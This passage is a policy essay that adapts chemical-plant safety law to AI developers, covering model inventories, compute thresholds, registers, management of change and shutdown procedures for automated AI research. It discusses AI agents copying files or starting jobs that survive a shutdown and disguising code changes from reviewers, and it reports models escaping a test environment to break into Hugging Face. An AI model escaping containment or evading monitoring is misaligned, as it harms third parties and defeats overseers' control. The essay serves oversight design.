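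Both extensions would be useful for AI. A model in training is an anticipated substance, and California's SB 53 already has a similar provision. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes among frontier developers anyone who has started training a large enough model and "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power. The rule on loss of control suggests listing a model's weights according to what somebody else could turn them into. Even if a developer has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, a thief with the weights can train it further until it complies. The inventory should therefore record what the model can do without its refusals.

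Article 4 sets out how a substance can come off the list. A member state that thinks a substance cannot cause a major accident sends the Commission its evidence on such properties as toxicity, boiling point and behaviour in a fire. The Commission considers the substance's physical form, how it spreads and, where appropriate, its packaging, and assesses whether a dangerous release is "impossible in practice" under both normal and reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. If it is, the Commission can propose a law to exclude the substance. The Commission can update most of the other annexes itself, but changing Annex I requires new legislation.

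This pace suits chlorine, whose toxicity has not changed since 1982. AI models change much faster, so California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions in SB 53 every year, though the department may only recommend updates, according to the National Law Review. An AI list would also need to allow removal on a ground that Article 4 lacks, that anyone can download an equally capable model. Guarding one company's copy then protects the public very little, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

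### The American list

OSHA's standard, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has no tiers. It sets a single threshold quantity for each toxic or reactive chemical, and the whole standard applies to any process that reaches it. The thresholds are far lower than Seveso's: 1,500 pounds (about 680 kilograms) for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for ammonia. The standard has no rule for adding different listed chemicals together, but the works with 8 tonnes of chlorine and 30 of ammonia would exceed both thresholds anyway if each gas belonged to a single process. It would have nearly twelve times the threshold for chlorine and more than six times the threshold for ammonia.

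The standard does add up the contents of connected equipment. It counts vessels as one process if they are joined by pipes or stand close enough for a release to involve them both, so an employer can't escape the standard by replacing one large tank with ten small ones in a row. This approach may suit AI better than Seveso's boundary around a location, since two AI models on the same network can work together even if their data centres are far apart.

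The standard exempts fuel that an employer burns only for its own purposes, such as heating a building or running vehicles, unless the fuel is part of a process with another covered chemical. An AI law could likewise leave a company's office assistant off the inventory unless it had access to the research systems. But a carelessly drawn exemption can leave out a serious hazard. The standard also exempts flammable liquids kept below their boiling point in unpressurised tanks, so a large fuel store may fall outside it altogether.

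### Training compute

Lawmakers who want a numerical threshold for AI have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning potential for large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and puts its heaviest duties on developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

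Training compute is a useful unit because a developer has to plan it before training starts, can record it precisely and can't easily hide it from the company that supplies the chips. Compute from different stages of training can also be added together. *California SB 53* (2025) counts the operations in the original training run together with those in later modifications, including reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. A developer therefore can't keep a model below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

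The evidence against relying on a training-compute threshold has become much stronger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A later clarification confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, an inspector who relied on California's 10^26 threshold alone would have had no reason to list several of the year's most capable models.

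The problem will probably get worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that improvements in algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about fifteen months. A law would have to lower its threshold tenfold in that time to keep covering the same ability.

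Training runs are also growing, which pushes lawmakers the other way, toward a higher threshold. The research group Epoch AI concluded that any law with a compute threshold must either cover many models or raise the threshold over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed Europe's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover hundreds of unremarkable models and still miss a dangerous one trained with less compute.

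How much a large number of models matters depends on what the law requires for each one. Three hundred models is a short list compared with the more than 11,000 installations under Seveso, but three hundred safety reports would be a lot of work for an authority that had never reviewed one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only to find models that deserve a closer look, through notification and then tests. Chemical law screens substances in much the same way. Under Note 9 of Annex I, an operator has to test a substance for explosive properties only if a United Nations screening procedure finds that it may have them.

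A screen does little good if it often misses what it is meant to find. For companies that an entity-based trigger already covers, the compute threshold could therefore be well below 10^25, since a false alarm would only require them to add an entry to a register and run a round of tests. Compute would then determine which models a developer has to examine, and their danger would be judged by other means.

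### Measured abilities

The most obvious thing to test is what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended network or help a novice make a biological weapon. These abilities are a much closer equivalent of a chemical's toxicity than compute is. But they are harder to measure, and Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that a regulatory trigger based on them gives developers a reason not to test for them.

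Annex I handles a similar problem with explosives by counting only the explosive content of an article if the operator knows it, and the whole article if not, so measuring can only help the operator. An AI law could likewise place every untested model above the compute screen in the most dangerous class until tests showed otherwise. Note 5 is less strict about substances outside the official classification, which operators must provisionally assign to the most similar entry on the list. A new AI model could similarly be assigned to the class of its closest predecessor or competitor.

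A presumption of danger would give developers a reason to test, but it would also reward weak tests. A model's score depends on its instructions, its tools and the testers' effort, so a developer who wanted a low score could allow too little time for testing. Results that moved a model to a lighter class would therefore have to come from independent testers or follow a public method. California may be heading that way, though its November recommendations are not yet law. They would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

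AI has no agreed hazard categories that a legislator could refer to, and presumptions cannot replace them. For chemicals, Annex I relies on a separate European regulation on classification, labelling and packaging, which follows a system that countries agreed through the United Nations. The regulation defines its hazard categories, so two laboratories testing the same liquid can expect similar answers. Even so, companies classify some substances themselves, and under the directive's recitals the Commission and national authorities should address this.

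Ho and colleagues developed a statistical method that could contribute to an inventory for AI developers. It links many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, to put models of different ages on one numerical scale, without assuming that ability rises with compute. Linking them helps because most benchmarks stop being useful within months or years, once models get almost everything right. A regulator could use such a scale to spot a model that is much stronger than its predecessors. The scale would be a poor measure of hazard by itself, because a high score could come from skill at mathematics or at hacking.

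OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Companies calculate it before reinforcement learning, when models learn much of their skill at writing code and solving problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore end up in different classes, and a hazard inventory would still need tests of the finished model.

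### Copies in operation

Tonnes measure how much of a substance is present. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of copies of a model running at once, because each copy can work on a separate task. The count matters most for dangers that depend on labour, such as searching thousands of computer networks for weaknesses or running thousands of experiments on a successor model.

Developers could produce such a count from records of their computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all the computing it uses, in hours of work by its specialised chips. Each entry would show the model, the user, the type of chip and the kind of work, with separate labels for research, serving customers, monitoring and running models for the company's own purposes. The log is meant to show whether companies have kept a promise to slow down. Dean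 and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If they are right, a regulator could use the same log to see how heavily a company was using a model it had never released.

Anthropic has started to publish figures somewhat like these. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing. Only the division of computing resembles a quantity in an inventory. Oversight is a control, like a gas detector, which a chemical operator would describe in its safety report. The share of research that AI performs matters a great deal, but it describes what the company does with the hazard more than how much of the hazard it holds.

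The number of copies is a bad measure of dangers that depend on knowledge. If a model can explain how to overcome the last obstacle in making a biological weapon, one copy answering one question may be enough. The number of copies also matters little for theft, since a thief needs to steal the weights only once.

### Safeguards and secrets

Whether chemical law covers a site depends on the state of the substance there, but usually not on the quality of the tank. A highly flammable liquid in ordinary storage usually counts once a site holds 5,000 tonnes, but the same liquid held under pressure above its boiling point counts from 10 tonnes, because it would escape as a cloud of vapour. Ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, has four entries. Ordinary fertiliser grade counts from 1,250 tonnes, while fertiliser that fails a detonation test counts from 10. Certain explosives move to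 a stricter category when unpacked, unless the operator can show that the hazard is unchanged.

These entries suggest that the public and helpful-only versions of a model could be treated as two grades, with a lower qualifying quantity for the helpful-only version, which lacks refusals. Only safeguards that are part of the weights would affect the grade. Access limits and monitoring software are more like the tank, so they would belong in the safety report.

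The grade should not affect how securely a developer stores the weights, because a thief can remove the refusals. An inventory would need to list two classes for each model, one for the version in use and one for what the weights could do without refusals. The first class would determine the developer's operating duties, and the second its security duties.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a developer train better models with less computing, are harder to list. They may be as valuable to a thief as any model, because a rival with the right methods could train its own. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. An inventory could in principle measure each method by the computing it saves. But the effects of independent methods multiply, so two methods that each halve the computing a model needs together cut it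 to a quarter, and a sum of fractions would understate the danger.

The practical objections to listing methods in the inventory seem decisive. Many of these methods are partly in employees' heads, nobody can say exactly how much one of them saves, and a ranked list of a company's best secrets would be very useful to a spy. Annex I covers phosgene but not the knowledge of how to make it. An AI law could leave methods out of the inventory and protect them through a general security duty, with records of who has access to them.

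### A sum for three models

Nobody appears to have published a summation rule for AI models, so the following classes and figures are invented. Suppose a law sorted models by their ability to attack computer systems. A class 1 model can carry out a serious attack on a well-defended network by itself. A class 2 model is useful to a skilled attacker but can't carry out such an attack alone. The qualifying quantities for class 1 are 5,000 running copies for the lower tier and 50,000 for the upper tier. For class 2, they are 500,000 and 5 million.

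A hypothetical developer has three models. It sells model A to the public. Model B is finished but unreleased, and the developer's researchers use a helpful-only version of it. Model C is still in training, and nobody has tested it properly, so the law presumes it belongs to class 1.

| Model | Status | Class as used | Class without refusals | Largest planned number of copies | Data centres holding the weights |
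|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On sale, with refusals | 2 | 2 | 200,000 | 12 |
| B | Unreleased, helpful-only | 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 2 |
| C | In training, untested | 1 (presumed) | 1 (presumed) | 1,500 | 1 |

None of the models reaches its lower-tier figure, but their fractions of those figures add up to 200,000/500,000 + 3,000/5,000 + 1,500/5,000, or 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.3, so the developer belongs to the lower tier. With the upper-tier figures the total is only 0.13. Without model C the lower-tier total would be exactly 1.0, still enough for the lower tier. Without model B, which is unreleased and accounts for fewer than 2 per cent of the running copies, it would be 0.7 and the developer would fall outside the law.

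Adding makes sense here because the copies could work at the same time. Three thousand copies of B and fifteen hundred of C can search more networks than either group alone, much as people downwind of a chemical plant can breathe both chlorine and ammonia. Adding copies across data centres also makes sense because every copy of A has the same weights. A trick that defeats the refusals in one will probably work on the others, so 200,000 copies in twelve buildings can fail together.

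The summation rule does not work for theft, because one stolen set of model B's weights would give the thief a class 1 model, and three sets would give him nothing more. The qualifying quantity for custody of a class 1 model should therefore be one complete copy, and holding that copy should put a developer directly in the upper tier. The imaginary developer would then need a safety report because of model B, whatever the sum comes to. The summation rule would matter mainly for companies that hold only class 2 models, and for duties that depend on scale, such as how many staff must monitor the agents.

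Adding can also overstate the danger. The rule treats 500,000 copies of a class 2 model as equal to 5,000 copies of a class 1 model, but if the weaker model can't find a way into a well-defended network, another hundred thousand copies may not find one either. Petrol is different because twice as much of it makes a bigger fire. In other cases adding understates the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example was a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons, used with a weaker model that does. Each might score close to zero in a biological total, but together they might deserve the highest class. One remedy, based on OSHA's rule on connected vessels, is to test models that can reach each other as a single system.

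Another weakness is that a planned number of copies is easy to change. Suppose the chips that run model A could run 100,000 copies of model B instead. Within hours, the developer's lower-tier total could go from 1.3 to 20.9 and its upper-tier total from 0.13 to about 2.1. A petrol depot could not be converted to store chlorine that quickly. OSHA's standard requires employers to record the "maximum intended inventory" of a process. An AI developer could similarly declare a maximum number of copies for each model, enforce it in the software that allocates chips, and inform the authority before raising it. Auditors could compare the maximum with a log like Dean and Larsen's.

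A large developer may produce many experimental models that are hardly worth listing. The 2 per cent rule is a good precedent because it depends on location as well as size. A small model on an isolated machine could be left out of the inventory, but it would have to be listed if it had permission to change another model's training code.

### Registering frontier models

Proposals for model registers come closest to a hazard inventory. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes one that she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly put forward in July 2023. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with a national registry before deploying them in the country. They would disclose each model's size, its training data, the tests they had run and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard or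 run any particular test, but they would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent entries.

A Seveso notification also mainly provides facts. It gives the operator's name and address, the person in charge, the substances with their quantities and physical form, the site's activity, and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. The two schemes differ in why something goes on the list. Chlorine is in Annex I because regulators know what it does. Hadfield and her co-authors proposed starting just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available, because governments lacked knowledge of models beyond that size. They did not claim that danger began there, and they expected the threshold to change.

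Hadfield's approach seems the better one to start with because it doesn't require agreed hazard classes, which AI lacks. It would also let officials see test results from several companies, which they would need to define such classes. But a register without classes puts the same duties on every model. It would have to develop into something like Annex I before officials could use it to decide who must submit a safety report.

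China registers algorithms and chatbots, Hadfield notes, while New York registers companies. The Governor of California says the state will create a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, and is fast-tracking a framework for independent organisations that assess models. Neither California measure would tell officials which unreleased models exist, though auditors with access to a company might find out.

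Hadfield would keep the entries confidential to the government, while Seveso lets the public ask for the inventory and the safety report, though authorities may withhold parts for reasons such as security. The case for confidentiality is stronger with AI, because a complete register would show a thief which models to steal and where to find them. A compromise would be to publish the number of models in each class and the share of computing used internally, and keep the locations and test results for inspectors.

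The biggest gap in the 2023 proposal is that its duties start only when a developer wants to deploy a model in the country. Its enforcement depends on deployment too. Commercial customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, just as employers do for hiring someone without permission to work, and the government could stop a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Hadfield suggests that customers' software might check the register each time it sent the model a request. She leaves open whether the check should apply when a business downloads a model and uses it only for its own work.

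The developer of an unreleased model like B is its own customer, so it would have little reason to enforce the rule against itself. A register could still cover the model if the duty to notify began when training did, as Seveso's begins before the tanks are full. But suspending the model's entry would not stop the developer from using it unless the authority could also inspect the developer and order it to shut the model down.

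## Automated AI research as a hazardous process

A complete register of models would not show an authority what a developer was doing with them. A chemical inventory lists chlorine the same way whether it sits in a sealed tank or feeds a reactor, but far more can go wrong at the reactor. Most of OSHA's process safety management standard deals with running equipment such as reactors, so it may be a better guide than the Seveso list for regulating developers that use AI models to build more capable ones.

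### Duties on a running process

The standard's duties apply to a process, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical, with connected vessels counted as one process. A company that builds a reactor to make a pesticide ingredient, for example, must write down the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature, pressure and flow, and the consequences of going outside them. The operators' instructions must explain how to avoid or correct such a deviation, and the company must certify every year that the instructions are current. Before any hazardous chemical enters the reactor, the company must also carry out a pre-startup safety review to confirm that the equipment matches its design, that adequate procedures are in place, that it has resolved the recommendations of its hazard analysis and that the operators have finished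 their training.

Once the reactor is running, management of change applies. Before anyone alters the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, which instructions need rewriting, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", defined in the standard as one that satisfies the design specification. Replacing a steel valve with an identical one qualifies. Replacing it with a brass valve does not, and OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* uses that swap as an example of a subtle change that may affect how operators should run the plant. The guidelines also count experiments, new products, revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms as changes.

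The written procedures must also state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown, assign the shutdown to qualified operators and explain how to restart afterwards.

### How much AI research AI now does

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could manage software tasks of about four minutes, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

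Models do worse where software can't check the answer. METR also asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's own figures show similarly uneven results for its agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they complete without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

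AI already does a large share of the work inside the companies. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. According to another Anthropic figure, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. OpenAI says its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes, and Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain.

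METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's progress. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

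Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks make AI research look much more automated than it is. He calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's published internal data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it has not released enough detail. His argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of fully automated research within a year or so, but a weaker reason to leave today's pipelines unregulated, because an unreliable agent with broad permissions can also cause an accident.

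Developers have begun to define stages of automation themselves. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the company's entry-level research jobs, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of the company's autonomy tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. That is thin support for such a consequential judgement. Naam mentions another threshold, which Anthropic expects to reach soon, at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. METR's range already extends past that threshold.

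In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says that, for now, people set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

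### Where the process begins and ends

Nobody appears to have applied OSHA's definition of a process to AI research, so the details have to be worked out by analogy. In the kind of pipeline that Stix and colleagues describe, agents take an experiment from the first idea to a change in the main training code. A large training run then produces a successor model, which takes over the agents' work after some tests. This is like a chemical plant in which the product of each batch runs the plant for the next one. Chan and colleagues stress that this loop can be short, since a developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture.

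By analogy with connected vessels, agents would belong to the same process if one could affect what another does. Agents that share a codebase, passwords or a way of exchanging messages would be connected. An agent that writes training code would also be connected to the model that the code trains. At a developer with one main codebase and a few large clusters of chips, nearly everything might count as a single process.

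That would reward developers for keeping projects apart, though it sounds excessive. OSHA advises companies that can't reduce their chemical stocks to consider dispersing them, so that a release in one place doesn't cause a release in another. An AI developer could similarly run a project on an isolated network, where its agents couldn't reach the main training code or the internet, and treat it as a separate, smaller process. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring isolation for some tests and uses of automated research systems.

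### What a safe operating limit could be

A chemist can often measure the temperature at which a mixture begins to decompose and set the limit some way below it. Nobody knows an equivalent figure for AI agents, but a developer could still limit, for example, how many hours an agent works before a person looks at the results, how much computing power it can commit to one experiment without approval, and which systems it can alter. Some limits would be minimums. If a reactor is too cold, unreacted material may build up and then react all at once, and a research pipeline can likewise have too little monitoring or too few people on duty. Anthropic already measures how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power, so some of the data exists.

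The first limits would be partly arbitrary but still useful, because under OSHA's guidelines operators can adjust a process freely within its limits, while anything outside them needs review and approval through management of change. If a developer had tested its monitoring only on agent runs of up to eight hours, eight hours would be its limit, and a 24-hour run would need new tests first. An inspector could check that the limit matched the tests without knowing where the real danger begins. The limit should not rise automatically with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, not how long a company can safely leave it unattended.

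Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. Such a limit resembles one on how fast a reactor heats up. It would be harder to enforce than a limit on working hours, because the developer measures a model's ability only after at least some of the training. By then, the only remedies are to keep the model out of the pipeline or restrict its permissions.

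### Starting up twice

At an industrial site, a pre-startup review takes place before hazardous material enters the equipment. An AI model has no dangerous abilities when training starts but may have several by the end, so a developer would need one review before a large training run and another before the new model does any work inside the company.

The review before training could confirm that the developer has made its storage for the weights secure, scheduled tests during the run and assigned someone to act on the results. The review before use would resemble OSHA's more closely. It would check that the isolated environment works as designed, that the monitoring tools can follow the new model as well as they followed the old one, that the staff on duty know how to stop the model, and that no serious finding from the hazard analysis remains open. The monitoring check is easy to neglect,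 because a monitor that worked on the previous model may miss what a more capable one does.

Under OSHA's standard, the employer carries out this review itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluators to test AI systems before internal use, which would be more demanding. The employer's own review seems a reasonable minimum, provided it leaves a record others can examine.

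### Whether a new checkpoint is a replacement in kind

Developers save many checkpoints, or copies of a model's weights, during training, and a company might move its research agents to a newer one every few weeks or days. If every new checkpoint counted as a replacement in kind, management of change would never apply to the model, the most important part of the process.

Under OSHA's definition, restoring the same model file from a backup is a replacement in kind, because nothing is different. A checkpoint that has had more training will rarely qualify, because nobody can write a specification that covers everything relevant about it. An engineer can predict how a valve will behave in service from its material, size and pressure rating. A developer can specify a model's size and training data, but has to test the model to find out what it can do, and the tests are incomplete. The safer default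 is to treat the new checkpoint as a change.

Fully reviewing every checkpoint would be impractical. OSHA's guidelines allow a plant that makes many batches with slightly different recipes to analyse one representative batch, so long as it has documented the chemistry for the full range of ingredients. An AI developer could likewise declare a range for the amount and type of further training and for scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and analyse that range once. A checkpoint within the range would need only the standard tests.

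The developer would have to compare each checkpoint with the last model it had fully reviewed, rather than with the previous checkpoint. Otherwise fifty small changes could add up to a large one without triggering a review, the problem Kwon and Casper found with internal systems.

Other parts of the pipeline also change, and small changes can have large effects. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging setting. Those crashes were obvious, but a setting that stopped recording some of the agents' actions might go unnoticed for weeks.

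OSHA says a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. For a significant change, it suggests a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. AI research might use a similar scale.

| Change to the research pipeline | Nearest chemical equivalent | Review before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring identical weights from a backup | Identical replacement valve | None, but an entry in the log |
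| Fixing an error in a script that prepares data | Minor, well-understood change | Checklist and one authorised reviewer |
| Using a checkpoint inside the declared range | Batch with slightly different ingredient ratios | Standard tests against the last fully reviewed model |
| Using a new model, or a checkpoint outside the range | New raw material or catalyst | Full hazard evaluation |
| Letting agents alter the main training code | New pipe between two vessels | Full hazard evaluation |
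| Altering or switching off monitoring | Change to alarms or interlocks | Full hazard evaluation, with approval from outside the research team |

Temporary changes need the same treatment as permanent ones. OSHA warns that they have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent, so it recommends a time limit for each. At an AI company, a researcher might give some agents internet access for a weekend experiment and forget to remove it on Monday.

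### The arithmetic of review

OSHA allows five years between hazard analyses. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months for that long, which is METR's rate but not a safe assumption, they would double about 17 times. That would multiply them by about 100,000, turning 27 hours into more than a thousand years of one person's work. The hazard analysis would then describe a process very different from the one in operation.

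Shortening the review cycle helps only up to a point. Horizons would grow about tenfold between yearly reviews, and by nearly 80 per cent even between quarterly ones.

These calculations don't depend much on METR's exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 per cent error in the doubling time would still leave between 15 and 19 doublings in five years. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecasts predicted makes more difference. But even if horizons on real research doubled only once a year, they would grow 32-fold in five years.

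A five-year interval between hazard analyses suits a chemical plant because the process mostly stays the same in between, and management of change covers the exceptions. In AI research, change is routine, so the developer would have to rely mainly on reviews triggered by changes. It could also do a full hazard analysis for each new generation of model. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so the developer would have time to do much of the analysis during training.

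The difficulty is finding enough people to review the code changes. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If each line takes as long to review as it did in 2024, an engineer who spent an hour a day on review then would now need eight hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

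AI can do part of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads each proposed code change before it is merged, and the company calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That would be a valuable filter, but the calculation provides little evidence of how well the reviewer would catch a change that an agent had tried to disguise. It would therefore be sensible to bar agents from approving changes to their own permissions, their monitoring or the training of their successors.

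Grading the changes makes the review workload manageable. If a company made 5,000 changes a day, giving each one fifteen minutes of human attention would take 1,250 hours, the full-time work of more than 150 people. If software handled the routine checklists and sent 1 per cent of the changes to experts for two hours each, the experts would spend 100 hours a day on them, work for about a dozen people. The sorting software would then be a safety device itself, so any change to it would belong in the bottom row of the table.

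### Stopping the pipeline

The reactor at Seveso ran out of control hours after its operators had stopped the batch and the stirrer. Turning everything off at once can also be the wrong response in an AI company. If the monitoring tools run on the same machines as the agents, a general shutdown would prevent staff from seeing what was happening when they most needed to. Some agents might also have copied files or started jobs elsewhere that would keep running after the shutdown.

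A written shutdown procedure could have staff first cancel the agents' passwords and network access, then stop new jobs, then halt the running ones, keeping the logs and monitors working until last. It would also have to list the conditions that require a shutdown, such as an unexplained transfer of model weights, an agent found outside its permitted network or a monitoring failure lasting longer than a set time. The procedure should keep OSHA's rule that qualified operators are responsible for shutdown. A named person on each shift should be able to stop the pipeline without approval from a manager who may be under pressure to finish a training run.

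The standard also requires employers to inspect and test emergency shutdown systems, and the guidelines recommend training operators on simulators that display abnormal conditions. Practice may matter more in AI research because, as Chan and colleagues warn, people could lose the expertise to find and fix problems as they become less involved. An engineer who has let agents manage the company's computers for a year may not remember how to do it alone.

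If the developer rents its computers, the procedure has to include the cloud company. Chan and colleagues propose that governments work with data centre operators and AI companies on ways to pause particular research workloads, which would do less damage than cutting the power to a whole building.

### Ordinary research and the laboratory exemption

One objection is that research consists of changes. A researcher may try dozens of variations in a week, most of them harmless and most of them failures, and requiring approval for each would make the work, including safety research, unbearably slow. The objection has some force because OSHA's guidelines list experimentation among the changes that need managing. The standard in the Code of Federal Regulations excludes shops, oil and gas drilling, and remote sites that are normally unoccupied, but it does not exclude laboratories.

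Chan and colleagues acknowledge the drawback of delayed progress and warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one. Management of change is less open to that abuse than official approvals, because the employer reviews its own changes and keeps the records. Grading the reviews also answers part of the objection about speed. Answering the rest requires exempting small-scale work, for which chemical law has a precedent.

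Section 68.115 of the EPA's accident-prevention rule lets a company leave a substance out of its threshold calculation while it makes, processes or uses the substance in a laboratory under the supervision of a technically qualified individual. The exemption doesn't cover specialty chemical production, pilot-plant-scale operations or activities outside the laboratory. Engineers build a pilot plant, a small version of a factory, to test whether a process that works in a flask also works in a tank. Often it doesn't, partly because a larger vessel has less surface area for its volume and loses heat more slowly.

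AI research has a similar problem with scale. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, with computing costs of about $18,000. But the result did not carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

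An exemption modelled on the EPA's would therefore cover experiments on small models, but not medium-sized training runs meant to show whether a method works at scale, which are the equivalent of pilot plants. Adding a successful method to the main training code would count as activity outside the laboratory and need a review. Most failed ideas would never reach that point.

The size limit would need regular revision. Suppose a law exempted training runs that used less than 1 per cent of the computing power of today's largest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a sixth each year. If that continued, in about two and a half years a run at the limit would produce a model as capable as today's largest. A limit set as a percentage of the developer's own largest run would be worse, because it would rise as the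 developer's runs grew.

A few grams of a toxic substance are much less dangerous than a tonne, but a powerful agent has all its abilities even when it runs a tiny experiment. The exemption would therefore have to depend on who or what does the work as well as on the size of the model under study. The EPA's condition about supervision would help here. A scientist who designs an experiment and reads the results would normally meet it, but someone who only glances each morning at a summary of what several hundred agents did overnight probably would not. The 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision in August might well fall outside the exemption, however small the individual experiments were.

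Developers could fairly reply that agents testing small models on a sealed network may be safer than a careless person with full access to the company's systems. The law could accept isolation in place of close supervision if the developer tests the isolation against the most capable model it intends to put inside.

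## Accidents and near misses: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed smaller break-ins of their own. Rules like those for chemical plants would have required an investigation well before anyone outside OpenAI suffered harm, but American AI laws arguably did not require a report even after the harm occurred.

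### What chemical law counts as an accident

Under Seveso III, an uncontrolled fire, explosion or large emission counts as a major accident if it involves a dangerous substance and leads to serious danger to human health or the environment, on or off the site. Actual harm is not required, so a large chlorine leak can count even if the wind carries it away from the nearest houses. The operator must inform the competent authority as soon as practicable, explain the circumstances and the steps it is taking, and update its account if further investigation finds facts that change it.

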